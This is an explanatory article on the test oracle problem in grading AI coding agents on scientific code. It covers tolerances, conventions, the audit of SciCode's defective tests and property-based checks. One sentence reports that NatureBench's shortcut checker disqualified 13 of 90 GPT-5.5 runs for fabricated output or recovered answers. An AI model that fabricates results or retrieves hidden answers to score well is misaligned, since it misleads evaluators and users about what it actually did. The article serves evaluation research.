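# Testing scientific code when the algorithm itself is in question: the oracle problem in evaluating AI coding agents

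## What a test needs, and what is missing when the algorithm is unknown

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging whether it behaves correctly. AI coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code with little human help, now work on scientific programs as well as ordinary software. Researchers evaluate them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with tests that determine whether the agent's code counts as a solution. The score is usually the share of tasks on which the code passes, so it is only as good as the tests. For scientific code, finding a way to judge the program's behavior is often harder than running it.

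A unit test, the simplest kind, checks one function on one example. Computer Things' *Oracle Testing* (2020) splits the test `assert mult(2,3) == 6` into two steps, running `mult` on the inputs 2 and 3 and comparing the result with an expected value. The expected value has to come from outside the program, in this case from basic arithmetic. If the function instead computes how far a landslide travels in half an hour, or the lowest energy of a molecule that nobody has measured, the programmer can still pick inputs but has no obvious expected value to compare the result with.

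### Where the expected output comes from

A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a program's output for a given input is correct. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. In the multiplication example, the oracle is the number 6 plus the equality sign; elsewhere it may be a formula, a second program or a specialist looking at a plot. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey, defines an oracle as a partial function from what the tester did and observed to true or false. "Partial" means that an oracle may work for some inputs and not others. For example, a physicist who knows the exact solution only for a perfect sphere has an oracle only for spheres.

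The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of judging a program's output when the correct output is unknown or would take too much work to find. Elaine Weyuker gave the classic account in a 1982 paper, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. Weyuker's plainest case is a program "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", which leaves no known answer to check it against. One partial remedy, which Weyuker had proposed with Davis, is a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently for the same purpose. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

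Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the source of the test's verdict. The largest group, 317, concerns *specified* oracles, which use a formal statement of what the program must do, such as the rule that pushing an item onto a stack that is not full and then removing it must give back the original stack. *Derived* oracles (245 publications) use other material, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program, a pseudo-oracle, or metamorphic relations, which connect the outputs for two or more related inputs. *Implicit* oracles (76) catch behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash or a write past the end of an array. The other 56 cover ways to reduce how much a person must check when no automatic oracle exists.

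Implicit oracles are easy to apply but weak for scientific code. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes an agent system for running scientific jobs on computing clusters. In one case, the agent adapted a published geophysical flow solver of 12,693 lines to run on many processor cores. The output was required to match the original's bit for bit, but it did not. The search for the cause led to a variable that the original program read before giving it a value. This error erased cells at the front of the advancing flow, and after thirty simulated minutes the flow height was wrong by up to 33 metres in places. The original solver had never crashed, and its output looked plausible. Comparing the two versions exposed the fault, which was in the version everybody had been treating as the reference.

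### Why scientific code is a hard case

Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies and found the oracle problem throughout. Scientists write much of this code to learn something new, so they have at best an approximate answer beforehand. Some programs produce output so complex that nobody can say what it should look like, and others use models too uncertain to give one correct answer. Requirements often become clear only as the work proceeds. *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science* (2019) cites a study of five computational science and engineering projects, which also found that establishing the right result in advance was often difficult and sometimes impossible.

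Even when the correct answer is known, a test can no longer require exact equality, as it did in the multiplication example. Computers store most real numbers in a limited number of binary digits and round off the rest. In the usual double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. Rounding also depends on the order of operations, so two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can differ in the last digits. Even the same program can give different results when it is compiled differently. When Liu and colleagues compiled their flow solver for newer processor instructions, the compiler merged multiplications and additions into single operations that round once instead of twice. The program ran about 27 percent faster, but its output was no longer bit-for-bit the same, so it would have failed an exact-equality test because of a compiler setting.

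Discretisation error, which arises when a program replaces something continuous with finite steps, is usually much larger. For example, the slope of eˣ at x = 0 is exactly 1, but a program that estimates it as (eʰ − 1)/h gets 1.0517 with a step of h = 0.1 and 1.0050 with h = 0.01. The error comes from the method, not a programming mistake, and shrinks as the step gets smaller.

An error of that size can hide a real mistake, and Kanewala and Bieman list rounding, truncation and simplified models among the things that mask faults. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on the heat equation, which describes how temperature spreads through a material. They chose a starting state for which two exact solutions exist, one for the continuous equation and one for the version on a grid. Their code differed from the grid solution by about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error alone. The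 discretisation error fell with the square of the grid spacing, as theory predicts for their method. Few scientific problems have both solutions, and with the continuous one alone they would have seen a single error that combined rounding and discretisation.

Simulations that draw random numbers are also harder to test because each run gives a different result. Fixing the generator's starting value makes two programs agree only if they also draw the numbers in the same order.

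Two correct programs can disagree because they follow different conventions. If v is an eigenvector of a matrix (a vector that the matrix only stretches), then so is −v, and a program can correctly return either. One program may give an energy in electronvolts and another in hartrees, which differ by a factor of about 27. One may number the sites of a crystal from 0 and another from 1. Unless the task states which convention to use, code that follows a different one from the expected output is still correct, but its results will differ, often by a wide margin.

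Testers deal with the small numerical differences by setting a tolerance, the largest difference from the expected value that a test accepts. The usual rule is the one in NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical arrays:

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|

Here a is the value under test, b is the reference value, atol is an absolute allowance and rtol a relative one. The defaults are atol = 10⁻⁸ and rtol = 10⁻⁵. For a reference value of 250, the rule allows a difference of about 0.0025, so 250.002 passes and 250.003 fails. But suppose a film is two nanometres thick and a program reports one nanometre. In metres, the values are 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 1 × 10⁻⁹. They differ by a tenth of atol, so the test accepts an answer that is half the correct value. It would also accept zero. If both values are in nanometres, the same error fails the test. NumPy's documentation warns about this case, but people still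 use the defaults.

A sensible tolerance depends on the numerical method, so a tester who does not know which method an agent will choose cannot work it out beforehand. Kanewala and Bieman cite an experiment in which a tighter tolerance caught more faults. However, a tolerance that is too tight fails correct programs whose rounding or step size differs from the reference's.

### Implementing, reproducing and discovering

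How much the tester knows about the method depends on the task. An agent may have to implement an algorithm the task specifies, reproduce one from trusted code or a paper, or discover one when the task states only a goal.

Implementation tasks are the easiest to test. If the task is to solve a given equation by a named method with a step of 0.01, the tester can write a *reference solution*, which is code taken to be correct, and store its outputs as *gold answers*. The agent's program and the reference solution then make the same discretisation error, so their outputs should differ only by about the rounding error, and the tolerance can be tight. The tester can also compare intermediate values. The problem is usually a convention that the task leaves unstated.

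In a reproduction task, the algorithm exists but the agent has to recover it. *AInsteinBench* (2025) removes working parts from scientific code repositories, including the Einstein Toolkit, a package for simulating black holes and other strong gravitational fields, and has agents rebuild them from the documentation and the surrounding code. It accepts any replacement that passes the tests in the restored package, rather than requiring a match with the original code, because the same function "usually has different ways of implementation". A tester therefore can't compare the two programs step by step, and has to decide which features of the original's output are essential and which only reflect how it was written.

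A tester has less to work from with a paper than with a repository, because papers leave out details. In another of their cases, Liu and colleagues had an agent reproduce the published evaluation of a weather-forecasting model from the forecasts that its author had released. The paper did not fully state how it had computed its scores, and it contained a unit discrepancy. The agent's results came within 2.1 percent of the published curves for one quantity and 2.4 percent for another. The paper contains no rule for deciding whether that is a success, though it looks like one. A close match can also mislead anyone who designs such a task. If an agent fills a gap in the description by trying several options and keeping the one that fits the published figure, the fit is no longer independent evidence that the agent got it right.

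In discovery the reference method drops out altogether. *NatureBench* (2026) consists of 90 tasks from papers in Nature-family journals, and its builders removed each paper's method from what the agent sees. The agent gets data and a goal. A hidden evaluator computes a quality measure m for its output, such as prediction error, and compares it with the paper's value:

g = ±(m − m_paper) / |m_paper|

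The sign is positive when a higher m is better and negative when a lower m is better, so g above zero always means an improvement on the paper. The builders excluded any measure that relied on components of the paper's own algorithm, because it could penalise a rival method merely for being different. Agreement with the paper's output would also be the wrong target, because an algorithm that beats the published one has to produce different output.

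That leaves the tester with a measure of how good the output is but no information about how the agent produced it. *NatureBench* therefore uses a language model to check each finished run for shortcuts such as fabricated output or recovered answers. This check disqualified 13 of the 90 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although those 13 had received scores. Most *NatureBench* tasks do have a hidden answer for every test input. But when an agent looks for a denser way to pack circles into a square, there is no answer key. The tester can measure the packing it returns but may have no way to look up the best one.

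### Two ways for a test to be wrong

A test makes a *false rejection* when it fails a correct solution and a *false acceptance* when it passes an incorrect one. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner calls these errors the false alarm and the miss, and treats every oracle as a useful tool that sometimes leads to the wrong decision. Barr and colleagues define the same errors against a hypothetical "ground truth" that is always right. In general, no oracle is both sound, meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and complete, meaning that it accepts everything that is correct.

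A benchmark score mixes the two errors together. Let p be the share of an agent's solutions that really are correct, r the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and f the share of incorrect solutions that they accept. The score is then

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

A score of 60 percent could come from an agent that is right 60 percent of the time and faces perfect tests. It could also come from an agent that is right 75 percent of the time if the tests reject a fifth of its correct work, or from one that is right half the time if the tests accept a fifth of its wrong work. The score alone cannot separate the agent's accuracy from these two test error rates, and running the benchmark again on the same solutions does not help. Somebody has to read solutions and check whether the tests judged them correctly. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this for a well-known scientific coding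 benchmark in *SciCode-Verified* and found 192 defects that rejected correct solutions and 8 tests that were too lenient.

Grading errors can affect some agents more than others, which can distort comparisons between them. Liu and colleagues compared their own system with a general coding agent on preparing job submissions for a cluster. Their first grader gave their system 10 out of 10 and the general agent 6 out of 10. The general agent wrote shell scripts, which often build file paths from variables, while their system wrote structured specifications, which state the paths outright. The grader handled the specifications better. After the researchers corrected it, both agents scored 10 out of 10.

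They found those false rejections by re-examining the failed submissions. False acceptances are harder to notice because few people recheck work that has passed. An agent that writes its own tests can also hide an error by repeating the same misunderstanding in both the code and the test. A designer's options for dealing with either kind of error depend on what is available to check the code against.

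| What the designer has | Check it allows | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference code for the same task | Run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs within a tolerance | A fault in the reference; a convention that the task never stated |
| A governing equation | Put the output back into the equation, shrink the step and watch the error fall, or compare runs on related inputs | Wrong code that happens to satisfy the chosen relations |
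| An answer that can be checked directly | Run an output checker, a program that decides whether the answer is valid without using the algorithm that produced it | Whether a better answer exists; whether the algorithm works on other inputs |
| A claim about all inputs | Prove it, if possible in a form that a computer can verify | A gap between the statement proved and the one intended |

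## Comparing with a reference solution and its stored outputs

Scientific coding benchmarks most commonly compare an agent's output with stored gold answers, because a computer can then do all the grading. The weakness of this design is that the gold answers reflect every choice in the reference solution, including choices that could differ in another correct program.

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used this design for research code in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Scientists supplied 80 problems, mostly from scripts they had written for their own work, and split them into 338 steps, each requiring one Python function. For each step, the model gets a description, the function's header, and a list of its inputs and outputs. It may also get a background text explaining the science. Fifteen problems have published solutions and are for development,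 and the other 65 are for testing.

The documentation for Inspect Evals' *SciCode*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, includes a typical test. The first step of problem 33 asks for a function that returns a 2×2 matrix describing the energy of an electron on a honeycomb lattice. The test calls the function with one set of seven numbers and compares the result with a stored matrix, using NumPy's `allclose` with its default tolerances. Other tests check a known scientific result. For example, a simulated grid of interacting magnets should lose its magnetization near a temperature of 2.269 in the model's units.

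Tian and colleagues validated every problem in three rounds. At least two scientists from the same field checked the question, the reference code and the tests. A scientist from another field checked that the question contained enough information. Then GPT-4 attempted the steps, and the scientists studied its mistakes, tightened tests that had let wrong code through and revised ambiguous questions. The process Tian and colleagues describe did not require a second scientist to write a solution from the question alone and compare its outputs with the gold answers. People who have read the reference code already know which sign or unit it uses, so they may not notice if the question leaves this out.

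*SciCode* counts a main problem as solved only if the code for every step passes all its tests, which magnifies the effect of test errors. If the tests wrongly failed one correct step in ten, independently of each other, a perfect programmer would be credited with solving only 59 percent (0.9⁵) of five-step problems and 21 percent of 15-step problems, the longest in *SciCode*.

In the first tests, in 2024, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 4.6 percent of the main problems without the background text and 12.3 percent with it. Princeton's HAL leaderboard later tested AI agents on the same problems. The best of the 33 entries on its *SciCode* page solved six of the 65 problems, and eight entries solved none. By July 2026 the strongest models were passing about 60 percent of the steps, but progress seemed to have stalled. On the public leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial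 Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56 percent, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the same scores, but it republishes them from Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent confirmation.

### What an audit of the tests found

The plateau could have meant that the remaining problems were too hard for the models or that the tests were wrong, so Hu and colleagues checked the tests. For each of the 65 test problems, a specialist ran the reference solution against its own tests, looked for errors and gaps in the question, and recalculated the gold answers where necessary. A second specialist then tried to reproduce each defect and refute each fix. Any fix that was refuted was revised. In problem 13, correcting one sign led to new tests for six later steps.

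They found 263 defects. One was an entire problem about focusing a laser beam, which they dropped because the question did not determine a unique answer and no method reproduced the stored one. Every score on the full set of 65 problems therefore counted one that no correct solution could pass. Of the other 262 defects, 192 could make the tests reject correct code, 8 made the tests too lenient, and 62 were neutral, such as spelling mistakes. Recognizing 150 of the 192 took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics, so proofreading would not have found them.

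The 192 defects affect 155 of the 287 scored steps and 58 of the 64 remaining main problems. If each defect had caused every solution to fail, no model could have passed more than 46 percent of the steps or 9 percent of the main problems. Most models did better than that on the original tests. A correct program can still pass a defective test if it happens to make the same choice as the reference.

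Hu and colleagues class 177 of the defects, including some lenient and neutral ones, as scientific and sort them into seven types:

| Type of defect | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaves a convention open | 77 | Whether a standard deviation divides by n or by n − 1 |
| A formula, sign or symmetry is wrong | 33 | An energy correction without its division by volume, which makes it 1,000 times too large in a typical case |
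| The test depends on one sequence of random numbers or one numerical scheme | 22 | A simulated magnet must match the stored one spin by spin |
| The test does not separate right from wrong code | 14 | Every test of a motion formula starts at position zero, so errors in handling the starting position do not show |
| The tolerance is too tight | 13 | A chaotic trajectory must still match after 40,000 steps |
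| The question and the gold answer contradict each other | 9 | The question excludes a boundary frequency that the reference keeps |
| No valid method reproduces the gold answer | 9 | The reference calculation stopped after ten rounds, before it had converged |

The other 85 defects are surface errors, such as physical constants missing their leading digits, references to earlier steps without the step number, and function headers that did not match their descriptions.

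Open conventions are the largest group. The task in problem 74 is to factor a matrix A into a matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length one and a matrix R with only zeros below its diagonal, so that A = QR. Householder's method does this with a series of reflections, each of which clears the entries below the diagonal in one column. The last column of a square matrix has no entries below the diagonal, so a final reflection there only reverses the signs of the last column of Q and the last diagonal entry of R, which leaves the product QR unchanged. Stopping before this reflection is just as valid. The reference solution applied it and got −1.498 for the last entry of R, so the test rejected programs that got +1.498.

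Problem 68 uses diffusion Monte Carlo, which estimates an atom's lowest energy by moving many "walkers" randomly through space, copying those in favorable places and removing others. The original test fixed the starting value of the random-number generator and compared the whole sequence of energies with a stored one. A program that moved or copied its walkers in a different order would use the random numbers differently and fail, even if it converged to the right energy. The corrected test averages the energy after a warm-up period and checks that the result is within 0.05 hartree of helium's known value, −2.903724 hartree.

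Some defects in the same group don't involve random numbers. In problem 13, a simulation of electromagnetic fields, the original tests compared the output with that of one time-stepping scheme. Other valid schemes produce outputs that differ from it by about 0.01, far more than the tolerance allowed. Hu and colleagues replaced the reference output with a much more accurate solution and set the tolerance based on the error they expected from the method.

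In problem 67, the code's answer had to agree with an exact formula to a relative tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵, about five times the relative spacing of double-precision numbers near 1. The calculation uses a matrix with 101 rows, and rounding alone gives a correct result an error of about 10⁻¹³, a hundred times the tolerance. The corrected tolerance is 10⁻⁸.

An answer more accurate than the reference can also fail. Problem 57 asks for the energy levels of a quantum oscillator. The reference solution tried energies on a coarse grid and returned the first one past each level. It gave 1.0289 for the lowest level, whose exact value is 1. The test therefore rejected programs that refined their estimates, although the problem did not require the unrefined value.

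### When the stored answer is wrong

An error in the reference can lead a test to reject correct code and accept wrong code at the same time. Problem 9 asks for the weighted Jacobi method, which solves a system of linear equations by improving a guess over and over. For each unknown, the method solves that unknown's own equation using the current values of the others, then moves a fraction ω of the way from the old value to the new one:

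xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − ω)xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ + (ω/aᵢᵢ)(bᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼxⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here k is the round number, aᵢⱼ are the coefficients and bᵢ are the right-hand sides. The formula in the question left out the first term, (1 − ω)xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾. The omission matters unless ω = 1, which makes the term zero.

A single equation, 2x = 2, is enough to show the effect. Its solution is 1. With ω = 0.5, the correct formula becomes x ← 0.5x + 0.5, which starts from x = 0, gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and tends to 1. Without the first term, every round gives 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.5, which is the solution of 4x = 2. A test that ran only one round from zero would miss the error, because both formulas give 0.5 there.

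Hu and colleagues list this as a defect that rejected correct code, but it seems to have accepted wrong code as well. When they later ran the corrected tests on old answers, this was one of the steps where some answers that had passed now failed. Those answers had presumably used the faulty formula, as the question asked.

Hu and colleagues' count of 8 lenient tests is too low, because they list another lenient step, 21.2, among the defects that cause correct code to be rejected. In that step, the code must calculate how strongly a semiconductor absorbs light. Two of the three gold answers were exactly zero, and the third was about 10⁻²⁷ because of the units. With the default absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸, a function that always returned zero passed the whole step.

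They do count the first test in problem 5 as lenient. It tests the Lanczos method, which helps find eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying by a matrix to build a series of perpendicular vectors. The test asked for six vectors, but the matrix and the starting vector were both the same when read backwards. Multiplying by the matrix preserves that symmetry, and only four independent vectors have it, so the method runs out of new directions after four. What a program returns for the last two depends on rounding or on how it handles the breakdown. This made the gold answer ambiguous, and a flawed program could pass. Using a starting vector without the symmetry fixed the test.

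The audit was mainly good at finding false rejections. To learn how often wrong code passes, a designer needs other checks, such as putting faults into correct programs or having a language model read the answers.

### Scores on the corrected tests

Hu and colleagues ran twelve models on the original and the corrected versions of the 64 problems, with the background text and the same grading software. The models had passed between 45 and 60 percent of the steps on the original version and passed between 84 and 98 percent on the corrected one. For main problems, the range went from 9–27 percent to 69–92 percent. Seven of the twelve show the pattern:

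| Model | Steps, original | Steps, corrected | Main problems, original | Main problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 25.0% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2% | 90.2% | 17.2% | 78.1% |
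| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |

The rankings also changed between the original and corrected versions. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth in main problems solved, and Kimi K3 fell from first to tenth on steps. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview grew from two main problems to eight.

Some of these changes in rank may be due to chance, because nearly all the scores come from a single run and one main problem is worth 1.6 percentage points. Seed 2.1 Pro originally led by a single problem. After the corrections, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 17 to 23 points on main problems but stayed at about 15 on steps. The overall rise in scores is much more certain than any one change in rank, since every model gained at least 29 points on steps and 53 on main problems.

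The best models score so high on the corrected version that it no longer separates them very well, at least when they have the background text. Five of the twelve models also tried the problems without that text, and their scores fell by 10 to 22 points on steps and 20 to 36 points on main problems. GPT-5.5 fell from 90.6 to 65.6 percent on main problems, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 87.5 to 51.6 percent.

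Hu and colleagues looked at 31 steps that at least two of three leading models failed without the background text and passed with it. Some of the errors were gaps in knowledge. In one problem about light scattering, the models used half the correct momentum. Others were slips in otherwise correct methods, such as halving a time step twice. In one case the question specified an unusual version of an equation, and all three models replaced it with the textbook version. A scientific coding test should find failures like these. The version without the background text is also closer to how a scientist would use a model, so it is more informative to report.

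The original *SciCode* has lost some of its influence. It made up 8 percent of version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combined score for language models, but it is not among the nine evaluations that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists for version 5.0.1.

### Did the corrections make the problems easier?

Hu and colleagues maintain that the corrections preserved the scientific difficulty. If so, the higher scores show that the models could already do this work. But the corrections changed the questions as well as the tests, and clearer questions can be easier to answer.

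One of their experiments partly separates the effect of correcting the tests from that of correcting the questions. They took the answers six models had written to the original questions and regraded them, unchanged, with the corrected tests. GPT-5.5 had passed 160 of the 287 steps. The same answers now passed 200, and when the model wrote new answers to the corrected questions, it passed 273. The corrected tests alone accounted for 40 of the 113 steps GPT-5.5 gained, or 35 percent. For the other three models with comparable figures, the share was between 20 and 27 percent. Regrading also raised the number of main problems solved from 13 to 25 for GPT-5.5 and from 6 to 19 for the weakest model.

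These shares are somewhat too low. Sixteen steps had new function headers or return formats, so some old answers failed only because they no longer fitted the tests. Still, most of the gain appeared only when the models wrote new answers. That part of the gain combines the effect of clearer questions with the luck of a fresh attempt. Hu and colleagues did not have the models answer the original questions a second time, which would have separated the two.

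Luck is unlikely to explain much of the gain, because a fresh attempt is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, and all four models passed between 73 and 90 more steps. Hu and colleagues also examined 164 steps that four models newly passed and traced every one to a documented correction. The clearer questions probably account for most of the remaining gain, so it matters what was added to them.

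Many additions only state conventions that a model cannot derive from physics, such as whether the reference numbers its subsystems from 0 or from 1. Other additions contain some of the science. In problem 32, on tiny particles held by laser beams, one correction supplied the formula for how stiffly each beam holds its particle. When the models worked without the background text, Claude Opus 4.8 left this stiffness out and Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled it. A model that is given the formula no longer needs to derive it. The same is true of corrections that spell out the numerical scheme in problem 55 and the long-range energy terms in problem 60.

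Designers face this trade-off whenever they grade against stored numbers. They can make the question specific enough that only one output is possible, but this removes decisions that a scientist would normally make. Changing the test to accept every valid output leaves those decisions to the model. Hu and colleagues did some of each. Their corrected scores are better evidence of what the models can do than the original scores, but they partly measure how well a model follows a detailed specification.

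The audit also lacks an outside check, since every reviewer co-wrote the paper. The second specialist on each problem confirmed or rejected the first one's findings instead of starting afresh, so the audit does not measure how often two experts would independently find the same defects. However, the log of changes is public, and many entries are easy to verify, for example by multiplying out Q and R or running the Jacobi formula by hand.

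### Writing gold answers that correct code can match

The usual check on a new benchmark is to confirm that the reference solution passes the tests. *MMSciCode* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for a newer collection of 624 functions from 285 research papers. The check finds tests that crash or contain typing errors, but it cannot show whether other correct programs would pass, because a program will nearly always match outputs that it produced itself. In the same study, experts who were allowed to look at the reference code still failed 2 of 30 problems, though that result alone does not show whether the experts or the tests were at fault.

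A better check is to have a second specialist write a solution from the question alone. If it disagrees with the reference, one of the two may be wrong, the question may be underspecified, or the tolerance may be too tight. Evaluators should check all three possibilities before testing any model. The comparison is more useful if the two solutions use different numerical methods.

**Conventions.** The audit log doubles as a list of what to specify. The items that recur are signs, units, whether counting starts at 0 or 1, the order of rows and columns, normalization, the base of logarithms, grid points and their endpoints, and which of two related quantities the function should return. Where the choice has no scientific importance, it is often better to leave it open and compare something that does not depend on it. Hu and colleagues rewrote a number of tests in this way:

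| What correct programs may do differently | What the corrected test compares |
|---|---|
| Scale a wave function by any constant | Both wave functions after scaling them to the same length |
| Multiply a quantum state by an overall phase | The size of the overlap between the states, ignoring the phase |
| Return separated signals in any order and with either sign | The correlation of each signal with its best match, which must be at least 0.99 |
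| Choose different basis vectors for states of equal energy | Eigenvalues and singular values, which are the same in every basis |

Before storing a number as the gold answer, the author should repeat the calculation with a smaller step, a stricter stopping rule or a longer run, and see which digits stay the same. In problem 23, which computes how much information a noisy channel can carry, the reference stopped early and stored 0.073167 instead of the converged value, 0.073194. The difference of 0.000027 is more than 30 times what NumPy's default tolerances allow for a number of this size, so a program that ran to convergence would have failed. The author should also check the test inputs, because zeros, symmetric matrices and points exactly on a boundary can hide errors or make the correct output ambiguous.

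A tolerance should be wider than the differences among correct programs and narrower than the effect of a plausible mistake, so the test writer has to estimate both. For the helium problem, Hu and colleagues ran their solution with several random seeds. It came within about 0.01 hartree of the known energy, or 0.022 after adding three standard errors, and they set the tolerance at 0.05. That leaves room for correct programs, but it may be too generous. The Hartree–Fock approximation, which ignores much of the way the two electrons avoid each other, gives helium an energy of about −2.862 hartree. This is only 0.042 from the true value, so it would pass. A tolerance of 0.03 would have accepted all their own runs and rejected Hartree–Fock. Sometimes no tolerance satisfies both conditions. In a chaotic simulation, rounding differences grow until two correct programs no longer agree, and the test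 writer has to shorten the run or compare averages.

Gold answers can go out of date when software libraries change, even if nobody edits the benchmark. When Hu and colleagues ran the original reference code in a current software environment, the gold answers for five steps changed. With the updated answers, all four models in their before-and-after comparison went from failing to passing on four of those steps. They do not count these cases among the 263 defects.

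They also graded every answer in two environments, one with library versions from 2024 and one with versions from 2025, and accepted it if it passed in either. For each of the four models they examined, 7 to 9 steps passed only because of this rule. Most of these steps were in problem 80, which loads a plotting library that was missing from the older environment, so every answer failed there before its own code ran. In problem 65, the newer environment accepted a number format that the older one rejected.

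Accepting a pass in either environment is reasonable for code that always gives the same result, but when a test depends on uncontrolled random draws, it gives the program a second try. If such a test accepts a certain wrong program 5 percent of the time, two independent tries raise that chance to almost 10 percent. One of the steps that passed only on the second try was a large Monte Carlo calculation, and Hu and colleagues could not establish why. It is safer to store the library versions with the gold answers, rerun the reference solution whenever the versions change, and find the cause of any difference before grading again.

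## Testing numerical code by properties its results must have

A tester who has no stored answer usually still knows some properties the correct answer must have. For example, the total mass in a closed container must stay the same, and halving the step size should cut the error by a predictable factor. These checks do not depend on choices made in the reference code, so they avoid many of the false rejections that Hu and colleagues found. False acceptances are the bigger risk, because an incorrect program can still pass these checks.

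### Problems with known answers

Many equations that have no general formula for their solution do have one in special cases. The tester runs the program on such a case and compares the output with the formula. Sometimes it is enough to know what happens at an extreme. In one *AInsteinBench* task, an agent had to write the starting state for a simulation of two massive objects connected by a wormhole. The code computes a factor ψ that determines the geometry of space at each point:

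ψ = 1 + Σₙ (1/sinh μn)(1/rₙ⁺ + 1/rₙ⁻), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Here μ controls the wormhole's throat, and rₙ⁺ and rₙ⁻ are the distances from the point to two mirror-image positions. The agent's version left out the 1 and gave half of the terms a minus sign. The benchmark detected this by comparing the code's output with stored data. The largest value of one component of the geometry was 80.18 in the stored data and 2.26 in the agent's output.

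Two checks would have caught the errors without any stored data. Far from both objects, space is almost flat, so ψ must approach 1, but in the agent's version it approaches 0. The arrangement is also symmetric, so ψ must be the same at equal distances above and below the middle plane, but in the agent's version it changes sign. The tester needs both checks, because code with only the 1 restored would pass the first, and code with only the signs corrected would pass the second.

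Special cases tend to leave out the difficult parts of a problem. The *method of manufactured solutions* avoids this by working backwards: the tester chooses a solution and then works out which problem it solves. Take steady heat flow along a rod of length 1, whose ends are held at temperature 0:

−d/dx(k du/dx) = f

The temperature is u, the conductivity is k, and f is the heat supplied at each point, known as the source term. Suppose the tester wants the solution to be u = sin(πx) in a rod with conductivity k = 1 + x. Putting both into the equation gives

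f = (1 + x)π² sin(πx) − π cos(πx)

The tester passes this f and k to the program and checks whether it returns sin(πx). The problem does not have to describe a real rod.

A plausible mistake is to take k outside the derivative and solve −k d²u/dx² = f. This equation is the same as the correct one when the conductivity is uniform, so no test on a uniform rod can find the error. On the manufactured problem, the temperature at the midpoint should be 1. As the grid is refined, the faulty program's result converges to about 0.980, while a correct program's error shrinks toward zero.

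The chosen solution has to make every term of the equation matter, or the test can miss errors in the terms that don't, as the test with the uniform rod does. Smooth solutions like this one also reveal little about how a program handles shock waves and other sudden jumps. The method only tests whether the program solves the stated equation, so a program can pass even if the equation is wrong for the physical system.

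### Measuring how fast the error shrinks

The *order of convergence* is the power of the step size at which a method's error shrinks. If E(h) is the error with step h, the tester runs the program with steps h and h/2 and calculates

p = log₂(E(h)/E(h/2))

An observed order of convergence p near 2 means that halving the step divides the error by about four. The tester compares p with the order that theory predicts for the method.

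The integral of eˣ from 0 to 1 is a convenient example because its exact value is e − 1, or about 1.71828. The trapezoid rule, which has order 2, divides the range into intervals, joins the points on the curve with straight lines and adds up the areas underneath. If an indexing mistake makes the program average each interval's left-hand height with itself instead of with the right-hand height, the trapezoids become rectangles and the order drops to 1.

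| Intervals | Error, trapezoid rule | Order | Error, faulty version | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1409 | | 0.718 | |
| 2 | 0.0356 | 1.98 | 0.394 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.0089 | 2.00 | 0.206 | 0.94 |

With 1,000 intervals, the faulty version is off by 0.00086, or 0.05 percent, so it passes a test with a tolerance of 1 percent, as it would with 50 or more intervals. The order test detects the fault after three short runs. A tighter tolerance would also catch it at 1,000 intervals, but the tester would have to know how accurate a correct program is at that step size, while the order test needs only the ratio of the errors.

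A convergence-order test can still reject correct code. The theoretical order appears only once the steps are small enough, which is why the faulty version gives 0.87 before it gets close to 1. When the steps are too small, rounding error takes over and the error stops shrinking. The order also depends on the test problem. For the integral of √x from 0 to 1, a correct trapezoid program has an order of only 1.5, because the curve is infinitely steep at 0. A tester should therefore use a smooth problem, halve the step several times, and set a minimum order instead of an exact one, so that an agent can choose a higher-order method. If the task leaves the choice of method open, the agent can state the order it expects for the tester to check.

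The tester can also estimate the order from the differences between successive results, without knowing the exact answer. For the trapezoid rule, the results for 1 and 2 intervals differ by 0.1052, and those for 2 and 4 intervals differ by 0.0267. The ratio is 3.94, which again gives an order of 1.98. This version of the test is weaker because a program can converge to the wrong number at the expected rate. If the trapezoid program doubled every result by mistake, both differences would double and the ratio would stay the same.

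*CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that 16 language models had written to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities vary in space and time. It ran each program on successively finer grids and counted it as convergent if the solutions got closer together. It also measured the order of convergence and separately compared the output with stored solutions.

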